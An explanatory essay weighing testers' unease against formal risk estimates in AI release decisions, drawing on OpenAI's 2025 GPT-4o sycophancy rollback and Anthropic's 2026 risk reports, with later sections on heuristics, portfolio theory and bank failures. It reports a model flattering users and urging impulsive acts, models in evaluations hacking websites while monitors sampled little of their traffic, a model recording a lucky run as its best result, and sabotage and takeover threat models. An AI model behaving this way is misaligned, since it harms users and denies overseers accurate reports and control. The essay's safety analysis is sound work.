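# When AI developers should act on unarticulated unease rather than explicit risk estimates

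## The question, and a release that went ahead despite testers' doubts

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test it and judge how much harm it might do. Sometimes the people who build the model and work with it every day sense that something is wrong, but the test results look acceptable and they cannot yet say what the problem is. The company then has to decide whether to delay, change or stop the release because of their unease, or to go ahead as planned. Doctors, engineers and statisticians have faced versions of this problem for much longer than AI developers have. Among AI companies, OpenAI provided an unusually clear example in the spring of 2025, because it published an account of its decision soon afterwards.

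### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, according to its longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The new signal added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to this scoring.

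*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Staff called the leading candidate HH, and it went through four kinds of check.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI tests a model without live users, on prepared questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI wrote that the results, including those on behaviour, "generally looked good". The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods), which it used more to track progress than to stop a release. It mentions no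 failure on any of these evaluations, but it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter and agree with its user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes how sycophancy can arise when a model tailors its answers to the quirks of the people who rate them instead of improving the answers.

In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions through clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

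That left "vibe checks", the company's term for having experienced staff talk at length with a model and judge whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should act. Some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about the change in its tone and style, and by OpenAI's account nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

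OpenAI framed the choice as whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and good A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI itself described more serious behaviour, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important".

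Accounts differ somewhat on how vague the hints were. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off. The two reporters describe the complaint in more detail than OpenAI does, writing that the model was too eager to prolong a conversation and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if some testers complained of tone while colleagues were already calling it sycophancy. The difference matters in practice because "this model flatters people" gives colleagues something to test, unlike a report only that it feels off.

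### Unease, estimates and deep uncertainty

Unarticulated unease is a person's sense that something is wrong, held before they can name the cause or put a probability on it. "It feels off" is a clear example. According to the Times, some of the OpenAI staff were already past that stage because they could name the fault, though nobody seems to have said how likely or how serious it was.

An explicit risk estimate is a written judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, with the evidence and reasoning behind it. It can be a number or a grade such as "very low". OpenAI describes no such judgement about sycophancy in April 2025. It had favourable scores, which are easily mistaken for one. A tally of thumbs-up clicks shows how users reacted to particular answers. A risk estimate would also have required asking how often the update might, for instance, encourage a user's delusion, and with what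 consequences. Because the testers' unease conflicted with good metrics rather than a risk estimate, the episode is weaker evidence than it first appears about how unease compares with a careful estimate.

Whether anyone could have made a careful estimate depends on what kind of ignorance the company was in. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer who covers ten thousand similar houses against fire deals in risk. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to be grouped in this way.

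Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, made a related distinction. Under his theory, a person assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the act with the best expected result. He compared this to the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing a bridge when you come to it. In that passage, which his son recalls in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage admitted that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by looking ahead to everything. He meant the theory for what he called "small worlds". *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* (Volz and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes a small world as one in which the decision maker knows all the alternatives, their consequences and their probabilities. Those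 conditions hold in roulette but not in choosing whom to marry.

Pittis, Koundouri and colleagues (2021), in *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds*, add that the list of hypotheses must be short and stay fixed over time. If someone thinks of a new hypothesis halfway through, it has no earlier probability for the evidence to revise, and adding it means redoing the probabilities of all the others. Deep uncertainty is the general name for being outside a small world, and it covers any situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model.

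In April 2025, OpenAI was deeply uncertain about how its changes would interact, but much less so about sycophancy as a possible harm. The company believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Such an interaction is hard to foresee, and there are too few similar updates to estimate how often it happens. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, a researcher had written about "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI knew of the harm but had not measured it in this model, which is a more ordinary failing than being unable to imagine it.

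Knight argued that his distinction makes no difference to how a person acts in a single case, because people turn their opinion into odds and act on them whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. A manager could have pressed an OpenAI tester for a number, and the tester might have said "one chance in five that we regret this". That figure would be explicit but not well founded. Knight did see a partial solution. Even when the situations all differ, one can group a single person's judgements, and over many of them the accidental errors tend to cancel. For testers this would mean keeping a record of each doubt and of what happened afterwards.

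### Simple rules and gut feelings

Heuristics are easy to confuse with gut feelings, because neither involves a full calculation. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately uses only part of the available information. Volz and Gigerenzer describe one called take-the-best, which is used to judge which of two things ranks higher on some measure. The user goes through the cues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that separates the two things, and picks the one it favours. For example, a person who remembers that Milan is a regional capital and Modena is not will answer "Milan" when asked which has more inhabitants, without checking any further cues.

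One can write down the rule, give it to a stranger, run it on old data and count the mistakes. A tester's feeling that a model is off can't be checked this way, because the tester cannot say which cues produced the feeling or how they combined.

A rule can, however, use the feeling as its input. Suppose a company decides to delay a release by a week if two testers who have each spent a week with the model think something is wrong. The rule is fully explicit, even though neither tester can explain the doubt. The company can apply it to the records of earlier releases and see how often it would have helped and how often it would have delayed a release needlessly. Evidence about simple rules is therefore separate from evidence about hunches, and good results for simple rules in forecasting or finance do not show that hunches are reliable. In April 2025 OpenAI had its testers' impressions but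 no formal requirement to give them any particular weight.

### Three answers in dispute

One answer is that developers should act on explicit estimates and the tests that inform them. Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety research at OpenAI, leans this way in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. He calls testing today's most important AI safety process and thinks OpenAI had not run the right tests before the April release, which suggests that the remedy is a better test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's main conclusion was much the same, that it urgently needed evaluations for sycophancy. This view is attractive because other people can inspect a written estimate, find the weak step and correct it, whereas they can only defer to a feeling or ignore it. Knight complained that people will readily treat a mere "hunch" as valid ground for action, even when it has no basis in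 their own minds.

A test protects only against the harm its designer had in mind. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release. He argues that with so many measurements, engineers can come to believe the list is complete and give too little weight to whatever is missing from it. He also thinks the preference for what can be measured is central to how researchers and engineers work, and he concedes that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". Adding a sycophancy test afterwards fills one gap in the list but does not help with the next harm that nobody has listed.

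The opposite answer is that unease should be able to block a decision. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would give OpenAI's vibe checkers a veto. If they collectively say that a model is off, those who want to launch it must persuade them otherwise. The software developer Simon Willison, in a 2025 note on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI moved some way towards this position when it promised to block launches on qualitative signals even where the metrics look good. The argument is that testers are most useful where the tests have gaps, so a company that demands test-like proof before listening to them defeats the purpose of employing them. This assumes that the testers have had a real chance to learn which impressions tend to accompany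 problems. A veto also gives testers an awkward kind of authority, since a developer cannot rebut an objection that comes without reasons.

A view between these is that unease is only a reason to look harder, and that staff should investigate the doubt and decide based on what they find. Mowshowitz accepts this as the minimum. He compares a bad vibe to Chesterton's fence, after the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why it was put there. In HH's case, the advice seems sound and easy to follow. If the company had asked its testers for the conversations that bothered them and read those carefully, it might well have noticed the flattery, particularly if some of the staff were already discussing it.

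But a search can also find nothing, and then "look harder" is no guide to what to do next. Mowshowitz says that a developer who still does not know why the vibes are off definitely cannot launch, which turns the investigation back into a veto. A developer who launches anyway has in effect followed the risk estimates after a delay. Much of the disagreement is about who has to convince whom once an honest search has found nothing, and how long the search may last.

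### Hits, false alarms and misses

The testers' doubts about HH are famous because they proved right. Had the update done well, OpenAI would have had no reason to write a post-mortem or mention that a few testers had found the tone odd. A case remembered for its outcome can't show how often such doubts are wrong. Estimating that requires counting the releases that went well and those that went badly, both with and without warnings.

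| | The update proves harmful | The update proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers sense something wrong** | Correct warning (HH, April 2025) | False alarm |
| **Testers sense nothing wrong** | Miss | Correct silence |

The same episode may also include a miss, meaning a danger that drew no warning. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known inside the company as GG, and presented it as more balanced. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report no objection to GG from the testers. If the testers raised none, their vibe checks caught one sycophantic model and missed another.

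The base rate is how often the harm occurs among comparable cases, before anyone considers a warning. Among OpenAI's five major updates, it would be one in five if only the withdrawn version counts as harmful, and at least two in five if GG also counts. Five cases are far too few to establish the rate.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a warning appears when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose the base rate of harm is 10%, so 10 of 100 updates are harmful. Testers feel uneasy about 8 of the 10 harmful updates (80%) and 18 of the 90 harmless ones (20%). The likelihood ratio is 4, so their unease is informative. But only 8 of their 26 warnings are right, so a company that blocked every update they felt uneasy about would stop 18 harmless updates along with most of the harmful ones. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt that something was off about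 an update that turned out well.

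## How AI developers estimate risk and where the estimates fall short

In April 2025, OpenAI had no written estimate of the risk of sycophancy to weigh against its testers' doubts. AI developers do write estimates for the harms that worry them most, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several documents in 2026 that show how it makes such estimates.

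### From a threat model to a signature

An estimate starts from a threat model, which describes who or what would cause a harm, what the AI would contribute and how bad the result could be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains four. First, people with limited resources might use AI to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Second, a better-equipped team might use it to make a new and far deadlier one. Third, an AI model might sabotage the organisation that relies on it. Fourth, AI might automate so much research that technology advances rapidly and upsets the balance of power.

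The developer then looks for evaluations that bear on each threat. To assess the threat from known biological weapons, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average score of 25%. Participants with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, averaged 63%, but all their plans contained a critical failure.

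To interpret such a result, the developer needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards or further assessment. The threshold is usually stated in words, so someone has to decide which test score corresponds to it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make these weapons, and for this trial Anthropic chose a ratio of 2.8 to represent it. Opus 4 fell short of that ratio, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for them.

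Developers can also change the cut-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, describes a trial in which biologists wrote out a procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful to cross it. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both cut-offs, but an average of 3 would have been a warning sign under the old cut-off and not under the new one.

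Developers next consider their safeguards. Anthropic's include filters that check conversations as they happen, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. The company grades each threat based on both the model's abilities and the safeguards. In February it rated the risk from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons low but with substantial uncertainty.

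The last step is sign-off. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a separate team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risk, then made the decision. Anthropic changed the policy the same month. Specialists still document their findings and colleagues still comment, but the officer now makes the final decision on how a new model affects the company's risk assessment.

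### Turning test scores into probabilities

A grade such as "very low" is an explicit risk estimate but not a probability. Anthropic, writing about automated research, said its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Quantitative risk modellers try to estimate likelihoods by breaking a harm into steps, showing experts how well an AI model scores on a benchmark (a standard test), and asking how an AI that good would change the odds at each step. They then multiply the answers to get an expected amount of harm.

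Suppose experts think that, without AI, ten groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and that each successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 deaths a year. After seeing the AI's benchmark score, they think twelve groups would try, each with a 2% chance. The expected toll rises to 240, so the AI adds 140 expected deaths a year. But if individual experts' estimates of the new chance of success range from 1.2% to 5%, the added toll could be anywhere from 44 to 500. A model like this is useful for finding which step matters most and where a safeguard would save the most lives. It is much less useful for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, because the benchmark score affects the result only through the experts' opinions of what it means for a real attacker.

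Developers have so far made limited public use of such models. Anthropic's February report cites a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on converting capability evaluations into risk assessments. It concludes only that AI could "materially increase the likelihood" of chemical and biological attacks, and that the methods remain very uncertain. The Opus 4.6 card mentions "quantitative risk modeling" as one reason to think the model gives too little help with biological weapons to cross the next threshold, but gives no probability for that judgement.

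Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows more of its calculation. The company announced this more capable model in April 2026 and decided not to release it generally. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so the company combined this figure with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output (its elasticity). The resulting multiplier for progress was below 2, and Anthropic thought staff productivity would have to rise roughly another tenfold to reach 2.

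That remark implies a value for the elasticity. If the elasticity *e* is constant, progress is proportional to output raised to the power *e*. If a fortyfold gain in output doubles the rate of progress, then 40^*e* = 2, so *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of only 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the rate of progress. The reassuring answer therefore depends on an elasticity that is hard to measure and on people's impressions of their own productivity.

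### What a written estimate makes possible

Anthropic has let outsiders check its written risk estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reports receiving an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and it expected the public version to change accordingly.

Written estimates also allow comparison. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, to be very low for Mythos Preview but higher than for its earlier models. Readers can compare this estimate with the earlier documents and ask what changed. Outsiders can also look at several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google,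 Meta and OpenAI.

A written risk grade can be publicly shown to be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also raised its February risk grade from "very low" to "low", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document. Real-time filters had been among the safeguards behind the February grade, so readers could see which part of the argument had failed. A tester who had only felt uneasy in February would have left no such record, whether right or wrong.

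This is the strongest argument for explicit estimates. It holds even if the first estimates are inaccurate, as long as developers can show what they based them on. By early 2026, that was becoming harder to do.

### When the tests run out

To show that a model cannot automate AI research, Anthropic used tasks that any competent researcher should manage. A model that fails them presumably lacks the ability. Passing is weaker evidence that a model has the ability, since it might do well on short, clearly specified tasks and still be very bad at running a project. Once a model passes nearly all of the tasks, the evaluation is saturated, meaning the scores are too high to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

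That had happened to most of these automated tests by the time of Opus 4.6. The scores below come from the two models' system cards.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up specialised computing code | 300× (about 40 hours of expert work) | 190×, or 427× with experimental software | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× (4–8 hours) | 34× | 52× |
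| Training a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning | 12 points (4 hours) | 21 | 31 |
| Scaled-down versions of real research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 66% | 77% |

The test's designer set the 0.6 threshold for the research projects by judgement. Opus 4.6 exceeded it by about 0.01, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had also exceeded it. Anthropic's rules called for closer scrutiny of a score above the threshold, so the test alone could no longer settle the matter.

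The Opus 4.6 card also acknowledges that staff under time pressure used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that teams might come to accept code they did not fully understand. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some earlier models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6, and the results did not change any decision.

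### The survey of sixteen staff

Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the tools and software around Opus 4.6 were more than 50% likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought such a replacement was already possible.

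Anthropic then contacted the last five. It had some reason to, since several had given other answers that fitted badly with these, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In the card, Anthropic reported the result as "0 of 16" and called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous" than for any previous model. It prepared the sabotage report partly because it was unsure whether the threshold had been reached.

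METR published its assessment of the reasoning in May. METR's (2026) summary of its original review objects that Anthropic counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but an accurate summary would have said that fifteen people were below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

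The choice of answers was a more serious problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand, and the result would still have been 0 of 16. The survey could support the claim that staff thought the model would probably not reach the threshold, but a claim of "very low" risk needs much stronger evidence. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

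Anthropic followed up only with survey respondents whose answers implied more risk, which METR regarded as a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people. Respondents read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

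Even with better wording, employees might not have known enough to answer the survey accurately. METR had run randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity, which made it doubt that people answer such surveys accurately. It was especially sceptical of guesses about how far better tools could improve a model when the respondents had spent little time using it. Anthropic had deliberately included people other than its heaviest users, because the heaviest users' jobs might be unusually easy to automate. The choice was defensible, but it probably brought in some people who knew the model less well.

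METR also questioned whether the survey justified the grade. It argued that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but that this needed an explicit argument. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low.

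Overall, METR judged that the report's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was correct. METR's confidence came largely from other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR said, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

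METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that the survey was a sound method. A weak method can reach a correct answer, just as a tester's hunch can, and some of the best evidence about Opus 4.6 became available only after public use, too late for a release decision. The review was also late given how fast Anthropic was moving. When METR officially began it on 6 March, Anthropic staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview for ten days, and the finished review does not cover that model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

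### Judgement on both sides

Anthropic relied on personal judgement more openly for Mythos Preview. It wrote in the card that its assessments of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up with these five this time, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

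Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and found that its models' abilities were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. If AI were causing the acceleration, the company might have been close to its threshold. It concluded that human research was responsible, mainly because the people who had made the advances said so in interviews. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research was sensitive.

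The main reason for the final verdict was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and observing their work, and the card says that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". Anthropic gave examples of failures to convey the intuition, including one in which the model was asked to make a program run faster. It ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. This behavior would be worrying in a human researcher, so the example helps explain the judgement, but Anthropic chose its examples to illustrate a view it already held.

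Like OpenAI's uneasy testers, the officer relied on an impression formed through long exposure to the model, and could give examples but not a full account of the reasons. The officer's impression, however, was reassuring. This may well be a sound way to judge a model, but if it is, a company cannot dismiss a tester's doubt merely because the tester argues the same way.

When a tester is uneasy but the risk estimate looks acceptable, the basis for the estimate matters a great deal. If the model has clearly failed a relevant test, the company has a measurement to compare with the tester's impression. If the estimate rests on a survey or an officer's experience, the company is choosing between two sets of impressions, one of which has a number or a grade attached. The survey result "0 of 16" is a count of opinions rather than a test score, and some of those opinions changed after a conversation.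 It is sensible to ask both sides the same questions, such as how long they worked with the model, on what tasks, and whether anyone gave them a fair chance to say they were worried.

Anthropic has since tried to restore some measurement with CoBench, introduced in its August report, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Unlike the old tests, CoBench leaves room for models to improve, but the 85% figure is again a judgement of what a score would mean.

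The same report raised the grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz writes that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The technology blog rud.is (2026) adds that the incidents all occurred in a part of Anthropic's traffic of which its monitors sampled 0.2%.

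Anthropic maintained that its written arguments probably still supported a risk grade of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. It could point to specific incidents, unlike a tester who only feels that a model is off, but it still let a general doubt about its reasoning override the grade that reasoning produced. Mowshowitz agreed with the change and leaned towards "medium". He also called the final choice among grades "kind of vibey" because no strict definition separates them.

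## When simple rules do better than optimised models

A quantitative risk model needs many estimates, such as a probability for each step of an attack. Each extra quantity makes the model more realistic, but it is also one more thing the modellers can get wrong. When they have little data, a cruder rule that leaves out most of these quantities can predict better. Statisticians can explain fairly precisely why this happens, and researchers have tested it on cities, share portfolios and banks.

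### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to a sample of data and then uses it to predict new cases. The average squared error of the predictions has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

If the forecaster drew many samples of the same size and fitted the model separately to each, bias would be the gap between the average of the fitted models and the truth. Variance would be how widely the fitted models scatter around their average. Noise is the randomness in new cases, which no model can remove. Leaving information out of a model often adds bias, but total error falls if this reduces variance by more.

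Suppose someone wants to estimate an average from *n* observations with a standard deviation of 10. The sample mean has no bias and a variance of 10²/*n*, so its mean squared error is 100/*n*. Someone else ignores the data and always gives the same guess, which is off by 4. The guess never varies, so its mean squared error is just its squared bias, 4² = 16. With four observations, the sample mean has an error of 25, so the guess is better. The errors are equal at *n* = 6.25, so the guess is more accurate with up to six observations and the sample mean is more accurate with seven or more. The guess does this well only because it is fairly close to the truth. If it were off by 10, the sample mean would be more accurate from the second observation.

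Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) show the same effect in *Homo Heuristicus* with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 observations. Polynomials of higher degree can bend more often, so they fitted the samples more closely. But the error in predicting new observations was lowest for a polynomial of degree 4 and rose for lower and higher degrees. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a climate whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match such a curve. The degree-10 polynomial had bent to follow the noise in each sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

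### Take-the-best against regression

The best-known test of a simple rule concerns take-the-best, a heuristic for choosing between two options. The user first calculates each cue's validity, which is the share of correct answers it gave in past cases where the two options differed on it. The user then checks the cues from most to least valid and decides by the first one that separates the options.

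*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in 50 American cities. Rent control is the most valid cue, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the user correctly predicts more homelessness in Los Angeles. New York also has rent control, so the user wrongly ranks it above Chicago, although New York has 5,024 homeless people per million and Chicago has 6,618. The user does not look at the other five cues in either case.

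Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein reported a larger test in 1999, covering 20 prediction problems that included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high-school drop-out rates. The data sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. They set up each method using half of the objects, then counted how often it picked the right member of a pair from the other half. Multiple regression calculates the cue weights that best fit the first half. Tallying gives every cue the same weight and counts how many favour each option. Minimalist works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results.

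| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the original data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best's accuracy fell by four. When Gigerenzer's team asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to finish 5 to 10 points behind regression.

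The three-point lead over regression disappears when regression is given the full data. In *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, a review of the book that contains the test, the economist Jason Collins notes that the researchers had given regression only the direction of each cue, such as whether a city's unemployment was above the median, and not the actual rate. With the full figures, regression tied with take-the-best at 76%. Collins adds that only two of the data sets had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30, which favours a simple rule. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by about three points, although it needed days of computing time. This is a weaker result than "less is more", but it still shows that elaborate weighting often gains very little over a single good reason on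 small data sets.

Much of take-the-best's success seems to come from ignoring the links between cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that re-ranks the remaining cues in light of those already used. The re-ranking version fits past data better, but it predicted German city populations less accurately. They then built two artificial environments to see where the errors came from. The ordinary version won in one and lost in the other, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both. The ordinary version had no bias in the environment where it lost, so even a rule that is right on average can be the worse choice.

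### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar choice about whether to estimate risk and return. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model, published in 1952, finds the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk. To use it for 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. An investor who puts 1/*N* of the money into each of *N* assets needs none of these estimates.

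DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. They estimated the models from a rolling window of past months and tested them on the months that followed. No model was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading. For assets resembling US shares, they calculated that the standard model would need about 250 years of monthly data to overtake equal division with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Analysts typically use five or ten years.

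*1/N* (2006), a working version of DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's paper, gives an example that helps explain why the model needs so much data. Two assets have the same expected return of 8% and the same volatility, and their prices move almost in step. The best portfolio is half of each. But if an analyst mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the model treats the one-point error as a real difference and puts 635% of the investor's wealth into that asset and minus 535% into the other, which means selling borrowed holdings worth more than five times that wealth.

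The 500-year figure, a popular argument for simplicity, is open to challenge. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins describes an objection by Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), who blame the optimised portfolios' poor results on short rolling windows. In February 2009, a five-year window gave a return of −5.66% for US shares and about 3% for bonds. No investor who expected those returns would hold shares, so they are a poor input for any model. Kritzman and his co-authors found that optimised portfolios did better than equal ones when the models used longer records, or even invented but plausible expectations. Collins no longer thinks the original study establishes a need for 500 years of data. He also warns that researchers who report that optimised portfolios do better may have tried many variants and published the successful ones. Equal division still requires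 a judgement, since an investor with two bonds and three shares has to decide whether to split the money equally between the two asset classes or among all five holdings.

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal division on every dataset, though more strategies than before beat it on at least one. With ten years of data, the standard model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on a set of 24 US portfolios, against 0.19 for equal division. On a set of US industries, it had 0.06, against 0.22. Optimising could therefore do much better than equal division, but an investor would have needed to know in advance which kind of market they were in.

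### Signs of a failing bank

Bank supervisors have a problem closer to an AI developer's, because they must decide whether to raise an alarm. In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues at the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development report that simple indicators often did better than complex ones at identifying the banks that failed in the financial crisis. They examined 116 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, of which 42 had failed by the end of 2009.

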